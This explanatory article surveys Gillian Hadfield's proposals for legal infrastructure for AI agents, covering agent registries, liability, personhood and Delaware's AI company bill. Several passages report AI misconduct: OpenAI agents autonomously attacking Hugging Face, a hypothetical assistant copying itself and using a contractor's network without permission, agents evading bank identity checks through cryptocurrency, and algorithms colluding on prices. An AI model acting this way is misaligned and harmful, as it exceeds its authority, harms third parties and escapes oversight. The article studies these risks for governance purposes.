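# Gillian Hadfield's proposals for legal infrastructure for an economy of AI agents

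## Why an economy of AI agents would need new legal institutions

Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, with a law degree and an economics doctorate from Stanford. She advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023 and now also works part-time as a visiting researcher at Google. She and the MIT economist Andrew Koh wrote *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a handbook chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) on what may happen when software begins to buy, sell and bargain on people's behalf. Hadfield argues that the legal institutions of market economies developed around people and companies, and that the AI agents now entering those markets fit neither category. She proposes registering agents, making someone or something answerable for what they do, and licensing private companies to compete as regulators of AI.

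An AI agent here means an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as email, payments or code. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter in the same handbook, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues count as principals both the shopper who sends out an agent and the business that uses one to deal with customers. The counterparty is whoever deals with the agent, such as a seller, a bank or another agent.

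Hadfield uses "legal infrastructure" to mean the rules, institutions and processes by which a society makes and applies its substantive legal rules. For example, a duty to refund the buyer of faulty goods is a substantive rule, while the company register where the buyer looks up whom to sue and the court that hears the case are infrastructure. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that most work on governing AI has focused on substantive rules and that debates have largely overlooked infrastructure.

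Hadfield's standard example of what agents might do comes from Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed a test in which an AI is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. To pass, the system would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. A person would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers.

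Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, a commentary for *Fortune*, imagined the same test with that person mostly absent. Her agent controls the bank account and makes the contracts itself. It opens an online store and builds a commercial reputation. It may also hire workers, set prices, seek regulatory approvals, and respond to claims that it broke a contract, infringed a copyright or behaved anticompetitively. These are legal acts, and they work today because an identifiable person or company is responsible for each one. Employers check that new workers may legally work in the country. A new business registers a unique name, an address and the name of someone others can sue. No such requirement applied to agents when Hadfield wrote, and she complained that they could start doing business anywhere, at any time.

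In the same essay, Hadfield argues that humans outstripped other species because their groups learned to specialize and trade, so that one person could gather berries while another fetched water. This requires confidence that others will do their part, which norms, rules and institutions provide. She therefore worries about "AI that messes up these intricate evolved systems of cooperation" rather than rogue AI that wants to crush humanity. She adds that safety testers mostly examine one model at a time, while almost nobody knows what happens when millions of agents deal with people, with each other and with sub-agents they create. The evolutionary account is only a sketch, and a reader can doubt it and still accept that strangers trade more readily when they can rely on each other or on a court.

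### How agents could disturb markets and firms

Hadfield and Koh caution against simply substituting AI agents for the people in economists' models of rational buyers and sellers. Some experiments support the substitution, finding that language models often choose as though they were maximizing expected utility, the textbook definition of rational choice under risk. But other researchers dispute that language models have stable preferences, and developers cannot be sure what goal a trained system is pursuing. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

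The argument starts from incomplete instructions. No contract covers every contingency, and the parties fill the gaps with shared norms. Someone who instructs an agent, or designs the reward that trains it, also leaves gaps but can't count on shared norms to fill them. How much this matters depends on the task. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the agent needs to know little more than how the owner weighs price against speed, with buying one, where the client may care about schools, commuting time, layout and dozens of other things. Hadfield and Koh, in the September 2025 version of their chapter, cite a theoretical model by Liang in which AI "clones" look for a partner on people's behalf among an unlimited number of other clones. When enough characteristics matter in this model, small errors in how the clones represent their owners leave people worse off than if they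 had met just two candidates in person.

An AI agent's choices may differ from what its principal wants, so the principal may get the wrong goods. If many agents err, prices may also stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh say this price distortion disappears if each buyer is too small to move the price and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero.

The pattern of errors matters more here than how many there are, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 buyers each send out an agent, and 500 of the agents should choose seller A and 500 seller B.

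| What goes wrong | Choose A | Choose B | Buyers with the wrong seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 10% of all agents err, independently and in both directions | 500 on average | 500 on average | 100 on average |
| 10% of the agents meant for B err, and none of the others | 550 | 450 | 50 |

In the middle case the errors cancel, and chance moves the split by only about ten on a given day. In the last case half as many buyers get the wrong seller, but A sees more demand than its product merits and may raise its price, while B may cut back. Even without an overall bias, it matters whether the agents' errors are independent. If all the agents run on one model with a flaw that favors A on some days and B on others, demand for each seller averages 500 over the year but is off by 50 every day.

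Hadfield and Koh say errors could align like this if agents systematically favor certain marketplaces or if a third party manipulates them. They also accept that some distortions may not hurt consumers overall. Agents make it easier to search and compare prices, and in a model by Dai and Koh, the gap between what people want and what their agents choose lowers prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after accounting for the agents' mistakes.

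Sellers use algorithms too, and pricing algorithms can learn to collude. The chapter cites laboratory studies and evidence from Germany's petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. In another study it discusses, Dou, Goldstein and Ji let self-teaching algorithms trade in a variant of the Kyle model, a standard model of financial markets in which traders with private information place orders and the price responds. The algorithms couldn't see each other's trades and could only infer them from price movements, which random noise also affected. They colluded anyway. Hadfield and Koh explain that noise sometimes made aggressive trading look bad, so an algorithm dropped that strategy too early and never learned that it might have been profitable. Once every algorithm had done this, they all traded cautiously, much as a cartel would have wanted. These were simulated traders, and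 real markets may differ, but the study describes how algorithms could collude without anyone agreeing to it. Related work by Abada and Lambin suggests a remedy, which is to force algorithms to keep experimenting, as this moves prices back toward the competitive level.

Hadfield and Koh also see a problem with using AI agents to bargain. A principal does better with a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than the principal is, and it is much easier to design an AI agent that way than to find such a person. If both sides use such agents, they may lose deals that would have benefited both.

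Economists since Ronald Coase have argued that the size of firms is limited by the cost of coordinating people, who pass on information slowly and sometimes shirk. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can try to build them not to shirk. Agents also generate data as they work, which the firm can use to improve every copy, so a large producer's costs may keep falling. In a model that Koh built with Chen and Elliott, falling organizational costs suddenly shift the economy from many specialized firms to a few giants that operate across industries. That outcome is far from certain, because agents also lower the cost of dealing with outsiders, as Shahidi and colleagues stress. By Coase's reasoning, cheaper contracting gives a firm less reason to bring work in-house. Which saving will be larger is an empirical question left open in both chapters.

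Finally, if many firms run copies of the same agent, they may all make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the same episode in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They expect an agent economy to grow up unplanned and with open borders to the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to everybody else. They would prefer people to design those borders in advance, for instance by creating separate currencies for agents.

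### From the economics to the law

Trade over time and through intermediaries depends on property law, contract law and the law of agency, which determines when one party's acts bind another. Firms exist because corporate law creates them. Hadfield and Koh write that people built these institutions for human beings and will have to build digital ones that can structure AI agents' transactions and settle their disputes.

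Their chapter is a survey meant to interest economists in the subject, and in it they mostly pose questions. In the fourth section, on institutions, they state firmly that agents will need systems of identity and registration, which are missing at present. They set out other options without choosing among them. A human or company might be responsible for each agent, or the agent might have legal personhood and assets of its own. Records of past conduct might last for years or expire. Public or private bodies might license agents for sensitive work such as law or finance. Hadfield gives her own preferences in her other writing.

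The legal remedies also match the economic problems less closely than they first appear to. A register would help a cheated seller find the principal behind an agent, but it would do little about a thousand honest copies of one model that all favor seller A. To catch that, someone would have to test agents before they trade or track how many buyers depend on the same model.

### Will agents change the economy that much?

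Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, the chapter's discussant, responded in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), a comment published by the NBER. He accepts that agents are real and improving fast, then explains why they will affect the economy much less than they could in principle. He ranks five challenges from easiest to hardest: people must be able to explain the task to the agent; the agent must try to do it; it must still succeed once other agents and people respond; it must get information and help from people who may have reasons to withhold them; and partners, vendors, customers and regulators must permit it to act.

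Bryan assumes for the sake of argument that engineers will solve the first two. The others depend on habits, management, reputations and laws, which change slowly. He suggests that a farmer in 1885 might have expected electricity and the petrol engine to bring a lamp in the kitchen and an easier drive to market. The larger gains came from water pumps and tractors, but tractors needed new implements, bigger farms, grain silos and skilled mechanics. Thirty years later, many of those gains had still not arrived. His modern example is a 20,000-page contract that two agents have negotiated. He asks who will sign it and how either side knows that the other's agent represents anyone.

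Bryan agrees with Hadfield that new law is needed, including legal infrastructure that ties an agent placing orders to an owner, and rules on collusion between algorithms. But Hadfield feared in 2024 that a flood of agents would enter markets before such rules existed, while Bryan thinks the lack of rules is one reason agents are held back. They could both be right, because the scammers Hadfield mentions won't wait for rules, as a careful manufacturer will, to find out who is liable.

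Figures from late 2026 mostly support Bryan's view of shopping. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports a trial in which Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. About 54% of adults had used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a *New York Times* report that the payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That equals about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025.

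The fraud-prevention company Forter counted 197 times as many agent-placed orders on its network in late November 2026 as in the 2025 peak season, according to its *Agentic BFCM* (2026). Forter sells services to online shops and has an interest in the trend. It doesn't say what share of all orders agents placed, so the increase may have started from almost nothing. Agents also have uses beyond consumer shopping, and Bryan himself notes that programmers already work with them in production.

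Retailers already face his fifth challenge, permission. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that they are split over how much access to give agents, and that Amazon blocks outside ones. Many agents order without the shop's explicit permission. In the week of November 23, 80% of the agent orders that Forter recorded went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a human customer would, up from 15% in early September. The other 20% used protocols through which a shop knowingly lets agents check out. Technical standards let an agent prove its identity with each request, but if an agent does not use them, the shop may have no reliable way of knowing that it sold something to a machine.

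## Registering AI agents and the models behind them

If a shop unknowingly sells something to an AI agent and the payment fails, it doesn't know whom to pursue. Hadfield proposes to address this through registration, a legal duty to record a person, company or product with a government agency before it takes part in some activity.

Registration serves different purposes. A company's entry identifies whom to sue, so claimants don't have to find its shareholders. Police can use a car's number plate to find the owner after a collision, though the plate means little to a passer-by. Doctors and lawyers can lose their registration, which gives the state a way to punish misconduct. Hadfield and Koh trace registration to the fourth century BCE, when China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its population so that officials could tax and conscript people.

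Hadfield takes the word "legibility" from the scholar James Scott, who used it for a state's ability to see its people and their property. She distinguishes two kinds. Legibility to the state lets officials see who is doing what and decide whether to regulate it, and legibility to the courts lets an injured party name a defendant and serve papers. In her view, officials lost sight of AI when a few private companies came to hold most of the knowledge about large language models. Courts will have trouble with agents because a claimant may not know who sent them. She therefore proposes a register of the most advanced models for the state and a register of agents for the courts.

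### A confidential register of frontier models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) sets out the model register. Hadfield wrote it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then leading the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publisher. Under their plan, developers of the largest generative models would have to tell a secure government office how big each model is, how they trained it, on what data, and what they know it can do. Developers would keep the models and data files. Hadfield's 2026 paper adds the safety tests a developer has run to the list of required information. Models would not have to pass a test or meet a standard to be registered.

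The disclosures would be confidential. The draft of the EU's AI Act at the time would have put details of such models in a public database, which Hadfield and her co-authors thought would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation. Hadfield compares confidential disclosure to tax filing, where officials see accounts that competitors do not. Outside researchers would learn little from these disclosures, but she says legislators can pass separate transparency rules.

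Hadfield and her co-authors suggested a threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Nobody outside the companies knew what the next, larger models could do. Hadfield later explained that they had drawn the line "where the legibility problem for the state begins", not where they thought models became dangerous. A government could therefore open the register without first deciding whether AI may threaten humanity's existence. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research, but Hinton and Bengio think it may, while LeCun thinks the idea is ridiculous.

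Customers would do much of the enforcement. The law would forbid anyone to use an unregistered model, so customers would ask developers for proof of registration, and foreign developers would have to register to reach the market. If one company disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not yet tested for, the government could quickly halt use of the affected models by suspending their registrations. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check a model's registration status each time it sends a request.

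*AI Model Registries* (2024), which Hadfield wrote with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, works out the details. It proposes that developers register models before release, confirm or update each entry twice a year, and pay fines set as a percentage of annual turnover if they fail to comply. The paper would prefer to base the registration threshold on what models can do, but it finds capability tests inadequate and instead uses the number of parameters, the computing power used in training and the amount of training data. It also acknowledges that a leak from the register could help rivals, or people who want to build a dangerous model. Cuéllar co-wrote a more skeptical Stanford paper with Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. It questions whether disclosure and registration are technically and institutionally feasible, and complains that lawyers propose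 rules that may be technically impossible.

Some governments have tried narrower versions. McKernon and colleagues report that China announced a national register in 2021, and that developers of certain algorithms must submit basic details to it within ten days of publication. They also report that the EU's AI Act requires contact information for systems in high-risk uses such as policing and education. In the US, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025, and Hadfield's 2026 paper finds no US registration regime specific to AI.

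This plan is harder to apply to models that anyone can download. Hadfield's paper treats them as below the frontier because they were then considerably smaller than GPT-4, though she accepts that smaller models may need regulation as they become more capable. The best downloadable models now outperform GPT-4, so a threshold based on its capabilities would cover them, but one that rose with the frontier might not. A government can order a company to stop serving a model but can't recall copies people have already downloaded, though it could still penalize businesses for using unregistered ones. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to check should apply to a business that uses a downloaded model only internally.

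### A lasting identity for each agent

In her 2024 essay, Hadfield called for agents that transact online to register, and for anyone who deals with one to verify its registration, as employers must do with workers and banks with businesses. Her 2026 paper describes the registered identity as public, lasting and traceable, so that anyone with a claim could look the agent up, even months later, and find who must answer in court. Whether that is a person, a company or the agent itself is a further choice. An agent that broke the law or failed to meet training standards could lose its registration. Law-abiding counterparties would then refuse to deal with it, and it would stop earning money for its principal.

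An example with invented figures shows why the identity has to last. Suppose a trader earns 10 in each period of honest dealing, or 30 once by cheating a customer. The discount factor, δ, is what 1 received next period is worth to the trader today. If the register excludes cheats for good, cheating brings 30 and nothing more. Honesty is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

Honesty pays if this is at least 30, which requires δ to be at least 2/3. A business that cares about next month's sales almost as much as this month's easily meets that condition.

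Now suppose a trader who cheats can return at once under a new name that costs F. Cheating brings 30 − F today and honesty brings 10, with the same future business either way. Honesty therefore pays only if F is at least 20, however patient the trader is. Anyone can copy software in seconds, so a new name for an agent costs almost nothing unless the law or a registry makes it expensive. A registration fee of 20 would make it expensive enough but would also burden honest newcomers. A deposit that the registry returns to honest traders would cost them much less.

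Citing Kandori, Hadfield and Koh say that records sustain cooperation because they let others see and punish bad behavior. But they doubt that longer records are always better. Customers may choose mostly from a few agents with long, favorable histories, and deleting old records could give newcomers a chance. A permanent ban may also be too harsh for an agent that broke a contract by accident. And agents may be able to erase or fake their histories. In a model by Pei in which traders can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders but sometimes survives among "medium-lived" ones. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records to each other. They leave these choices open. A register could keep an agent's identity for as long as the agent operates and still delete its offenses after a few years.

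### The August 2026 design

Hadfield had already worked on the engineering with Chan, Wei and colleagues in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which describes three pieces: a link between an agent and a legal identity, certificates for facts such as which tools the agent can use, and an ID, carrying this information, for each running copy of the agent. The login tokens that websites issue today aren't enough, because each works for only one service. A token can't connect an agent's conduct at one shop with its conduct at another, or connect a sub-agent with the agent that created it. Chan and colleagues also warn about incompetent or captured certifiers. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often checked nothing, and Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

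In August 2026 Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the system the group designed. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to its principal and issues a pseudonymous identifier. As with a number plate, a counterparty learns little from the identifier but can ask the registry to trace the person behind it. The agent also files a profile that lists which models it runs on, how testers have evaluated them, whom it acts for, what it may do and who approved that.

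Each counterparty then decides how much to check. A bookshop might ignore identity or confirm only that an identifier exists, while a bank might ask who the principal is before it moves a large sum. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through due process after an agent has caused harm. The workshop also proposed "model deployment cards", regular reports in which AI companies would record how their models behave after release.

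Hadfield and her co-authors say that this scheme needs no new law or government body, because companies could build it from existing and proposed technical standards. That makes it much easier to start than the compulsory public register she proposed earlier, but also weaker. In her 2026 paper, she argued that a private registry can manage relations only among its members and the parties to a transaction, and that public registration would be necessary to cover everybody else. For example, a stranger whom an agent defrauds may have no contract with any registry. The two plans would fit together if private registries came first and a legislature later made them compulsory, although Hadfield and her co-authors don't say they intend this.

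Exclusion is also a weaker deterrent when checks are optional. In the example above, suppose an excluded trader meets one counterparty each period and cheats anyone who doesn't check. If half of them check, the trader averages 15 a period, more than the 10 from honest trade. Even a very patient trader would have reason to stay honest only if more than two-thirds checked.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes another voluntary way to register agents. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds legal protections, with limited liability as the incentive to join. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money set aside to pay claims, and an agreed procedure for disputes. Courts could still hold the people behind an agent liable if they abused the protection. The bond works much like the deposit in the example, since only traders who cheat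 lose it.

| | Hadfield's earlier call | August 2026 workshop | Werbach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the register | A public body | Third-party registries | A decentralized blockchain registry |
| Why an agent's principal would join | The law requires it | Counterparties may ask for it | Registration brings legal protections |
| What happens after harm | The victim can find whom to sue, and the state can revoke registration | The registry can trace the principal | In the top tier, a bond and a dispute procedure are in place |

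Werbach says his system doesn't depend on government mandates. It would still need some help from the state, because a private registry can't grant limited liability against strangers.

### Copies, privacy and evasion

A register works only if officials can tell one entry from another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that this is difficult with software because agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and a "single" agent often consists of several instances running on different models. If an agent sells faulty goods and then divides in two, it isn't obvious which half should carry the bad record. Hadfield addressed this problem in 2024, arguing that law is good at drawing artificial boundaries. For instance, it requires partnerships to dissolve formally before they can disappear. The workshop paper proposes that registries track each agent's ancestry,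 whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but it doesn't say how liability or reputation should pass from parent to copy.

Arbel and colleagues avoid some of this by registering, instead of the software, a legal entity that people own and agents run. The registry in *How to Count AIs* stores the entity's public keys, which are codes for checking digital signatures. A counterparty can use these keys to confirm in milliseconds that an agent acts for the entity, and it no longer matters much which copy of the agent signed.

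Privacy is harder to reconcile with reputation. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked records to identify valuable targets, and that losing anonymity could deter whistleblowers. Pseudonyms and neutral data holders reduce these risks. But the workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which in identity engineering usually means that each counterparty sees a different one, so two shops can't combine what they know about a customer, including whether the customer has cheated. If registries work this way, they will have to keep the records of misconduct themselves.

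Checks also cause friction, since people may have to prove that they aren't agents. A legal duty to verify agents also depends on telling them apart from people, because a shop can't check the registration of an agent that it mistakes for a human customer. Most of the agent orders in Forter's November figures came through ordinary web pages. Chan and colleagues suggested separate channels for agents, with simpler pages and higher usage limits to attract them. They advised building these before agents became good at using pages designed for people.

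Stricter controls may drive agents out of the banking system. Workshop participants considered limiting the kinds of payments agents can make and creating procedures for freezing the accounts of rogue agents. Hadfield and her co-authors concede that an agent shut out of banks could turn to cryptocurrency, where it would face no identity check and nobody could reverse its payments. They suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly authorizes it. This could work for models that the companies host, but it offers little protection against downloadable models, because users can retrain them.

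One reader commented on AI Frontiers, which published the proposal, that the plan assumes agents will present their credentials voluntarily. Criminals won't register under their own names, if they register at all. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly answered this problem in 2023, arguing that honest companies' compliance would make evaders stand out. That works if enough services turn unregistered agents away. The workshop's authors would start with risky activities such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesizing biological materials.

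In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16 over this and other alleged attacks. Because the agents could eventually be traced to OpenAI, the state had an established company to sue. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, is concerned with incidents in which "the only thing we can point at is the agent itself". A register can't provide a defendant in those incidents, though it could make it harder for such an agent to rent computers or open an account.

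### Official work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun technical work on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to show how organizations could apply existing identity standards to agents. Its questions included how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorization, how to keep tamper-proof logs, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. NIST started a blog series on the subject in August with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and continued it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the February paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST was still planning the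 project in November.

The project concerns agents inside organizations, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, and those are the agents that a seller or bank most needs to identify. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it.

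## Who answers for what an agent does

A claimant can use a register to find out whom to sue only once the law has settled who is responsible. Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop, opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the shop's stock, sets its prices and hires its employees (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). If Luna ordered goods and the bill went unpaid, a court might have to decide whether the supplier could claim from the people who launched the shop, the developer of the AI model, or only the money Luna controls.

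Hadfield and Koh write that the law could either make a person or company liable for everything an agent does or give the agent legal personhood. An agent with legal personhood could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, so it would pay claims from its own assets. Hadfield leaves this choice to governments, and her registration scheme would work with either rule. But in her 2026 paper, she sees "a reasonable chance" that markets will eventually need agents that can sue and be sued directly.

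### Making a person or company liable

Under the simpler rule, every agent that makes contracts would be registered to an identified person or company. The registered party could be the user who sent the agent out or the developer of the model it runs on. Liability could be strict, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

Hadfield and Koh doubt that existing law would support such a broad rule. Courts rarely hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. Even strict product liability has exceptions, such as when a consumer uses a product in a way its maker could not have expected. And agency law binds a principal only to acts the principal has authorized (actual authority) or has led outsiders to believe are authorized (apparent authority). For example, a firm is not normally bound if an office manager sent to buy printer paper agrees to buy a yacht.

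These limits become harder to apply as instructions get vaguer. "Go make $1 million" could authorize almost anything, and Hadfield and Koh say it is unclear whether users will have reliable ways to restrict what their agents do. They conclude that legislatures may have to write new liability rules, which would also change developers' incentives. It matters whether the developer or the user is liable, because a developer can change how every copy of a model behaves, while a user controls only the task and the budget.

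### Giving the agent its own assets

Hadfield's argument for personhood draws on the history of the corporation. Municipalities could own property and make contracts as far back as the Roman Republic, and medieval Europe revived the idea for guilds and trading companies. She explains that it was costly to trace every deal back to an association's members, and that outsiders knew little about the members' arrangements with each other. It could also seem unreasonable to make one member pay for another's unforeseeable acts. She thinks similar problems may lead the law to recognize agents as persons.

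Hadfield says agents would need assets or insurance to cover claims, since the right to sue an agent is of little use if the agent can't pay. The law might also regulate agents' relationships with users and developers, much as corporate law requires directors to act loyally and carefully and requires a shareholder vote on some decisions.

Suppose an agent holds $100,000 and causes a loss of $400,000. The figures are invented.

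| Who must pay | Victim receives | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| The agent, with compulsory insurance for the next $300,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| The agent and a principal who has at least $300,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| The agent and a principal who has only $50,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |

The rule also affects how careful the owner is. Suppose this loss has a 1% chance of happening each year and a safety check costing $2,000 would prevent it. The expected harm is $4,000 a year, so the check is worth doing. But if only the agent's money is at risk, the owner expects to lose just $1,000 and saves money by skipping the check. A wealthy principal who is liable for the full loss would pay for it. An insured owner would too, if the insurer charges about $3,000 less for agents that have passed. If the insurer can't tell which agents have passed, the owner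 again has too little reason to run the check.

Critics of personhood fear that owners would exploit this gap. An owner could give an agent very little money, send it into a risky business, withdraw the profits as they came in and leave creditors with an empty account. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledged the danger in their August 2026 article. They thought personhood might make counterparties more willing to deal with an agent, because they could sue it for breach of contract. But they found it unclear whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, or whether personhood was necessary, since someone can already be held accountable through tort law, property law and existing corporations.

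Ordinary companies already give owners some of the same protection. If someone puts $100,000 into a limited liability company that uses an AI agent, the company's creditors usually can't reach the owner's other assets, although courts sometimes make an exception when an owner has abused the company. Personhood would add to the problem mainly if its rules on capital and ownership were looser than those of company law.

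### A company that people own and agents run

*How to Count AIs* proposes registering human-owned entities called "A-corps", or algorithmic corporations. The A-corp would be the legal person, not the agents that run it.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib designed the A-corp to provide both "thin" identity, which links an agent's act to a human, and "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals. They illustrate the difference with a story set in 2030. A user taps "yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents tell the user that the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

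Thin identity would help the FBI find the humans behind each agent. But the user barely knew what was happening, so punishing the user may do little to change what agents do next time. Agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and their goals can differ from their users'. The three scholars therefore want the law to act on agents directly. A competent agent will tend to obey the law if breaking it means losing resources the agent needs for its goals, whether or not the agent is conscious or cares about the law. The penalty has to fall on the agent responsible, which requires thick identity.

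They expect an agent's boundaries to form around property, and don't try to find them by inspecting its software. Any agent needs money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both. The AI managing it would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to audit those below it. A-corps that delegated carelessly would lose their assets and fail. The survivors should behave like single actors with stable goals, which the law could deter with fines and damages.

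This prediction about how agents will behave depends on their planning far enough ahead to care about the company's future funds. An agent trained only to finish a job by tonight might not. A court also can't take more than the A-corp owns. An A-corp with $100,000 would have the same weak reason to prevent a $400,000 loss as the owner in the example above, and every A-corp that failed could leave victims unpaid. Its human owners could be liable where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but that would fill only part of the gap.

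### The case for treating agents as tools

Other legal scholars think the word "agent" has misled people. Deborah DeMott was the sole reporter, or lead drafter, of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of US agency law. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews DeMott's article on the subject and agrees with its main argument. In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for another, owes that person loyalty and is subject to their control. Agents can also be liable for losses, so they need assets. Software is not a person and has no assets of its own. DeMott therefore calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and says it is not the legal agent of either, however complex or independent it is.

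Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, likewise finds an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under common law. He suggests that the competing views could be reconciled by treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy.

DeMott's view removes one of Hadfield and Koh's doubts, because if an AI agent is only a tool, its user can't escape a contract by arguing that it exceeded its authority. A Canadian case shows how this can work without new law. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honor it. The airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and rejected the defense.

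The doubt about foreseeability is harder to resolve. People who use tools generally pay for accidents only if they were careless or a strict liability rule applies. So treating agents as tools makes it clearer who is bound by a contract an agent makes than who must compensate a stranger it harms.

DeMott would still borrow some ideas from agency law. If a business presents an AI tool to outsiders as able to act for it, apparent authority could be a basis for liability. Mik disagrees because apparent authority requires the outsider to reasonably believe that two parties are involved, a principal and an agent. Mik doubts that Amazon's customers would distinguish the company from its shopping bot. The doctrine is even harder to apply when the software works out of sight or when two AI agents deal with each other. It may also be redundant, because the user of a tool is already responsible for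 it. Mik's objection is weaker when a shopper's agent visits someone else's store, since the store may well realize that the agent represents a separate buyer.

DeMott and Mik also differ over what a company should be taken to know. Agency law treats a principal as knowing relevant facts that its agent knows. DeMott says applying this rule to AI could simplify lawsuits, though she sees problems with it. Mik is more cautious, because a company could be deemed to know everything its AI system knows or could infer, and this "knowledge" is hard to extract from a neural network.

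Desai and Riedl (2025), a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, make a more technical case in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They use agency law as a list of problems to solve and argue that software engineering already solves several of them, sometimes better than the law controls human agents. Software agents often act through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and the owner of the receiving program decides which requests to accept. For example, a pizza chain can program its system to reject an order for a thousand pizzas, which the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has worried an agent might place. Desai and Riedl point out that US online retail, worth more than $1 trillion, already relies on such controls. Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests.

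They do find that computer science has no real equivalent of a human agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, so they want developers to build these duties into training. They also want AI agents to explain themselves well enough for users to prevent or reverse mistakes. They oppose legal personhood for AI agents because it could bring rights and liability shields, which could erode accountability as people rely more on software. They cite Air Canada's defense as an example of what companies might argue.

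Technical controls work best for routine transactions, where a seller knows what a normal order looks like. They are less reliable against an agent that looks for ways around them, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Somebody also has to pay for the loss when the software permits a transaction that goes wrong.

### Delaware's AI company and other legislation

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, may test something close to an A-corp. In its annual report, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) said a subcommittee was working on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with some rules relaxed, for AI agents in corporate governance. A draft bill from June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent and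 owned by a single "member", either a person or another company.

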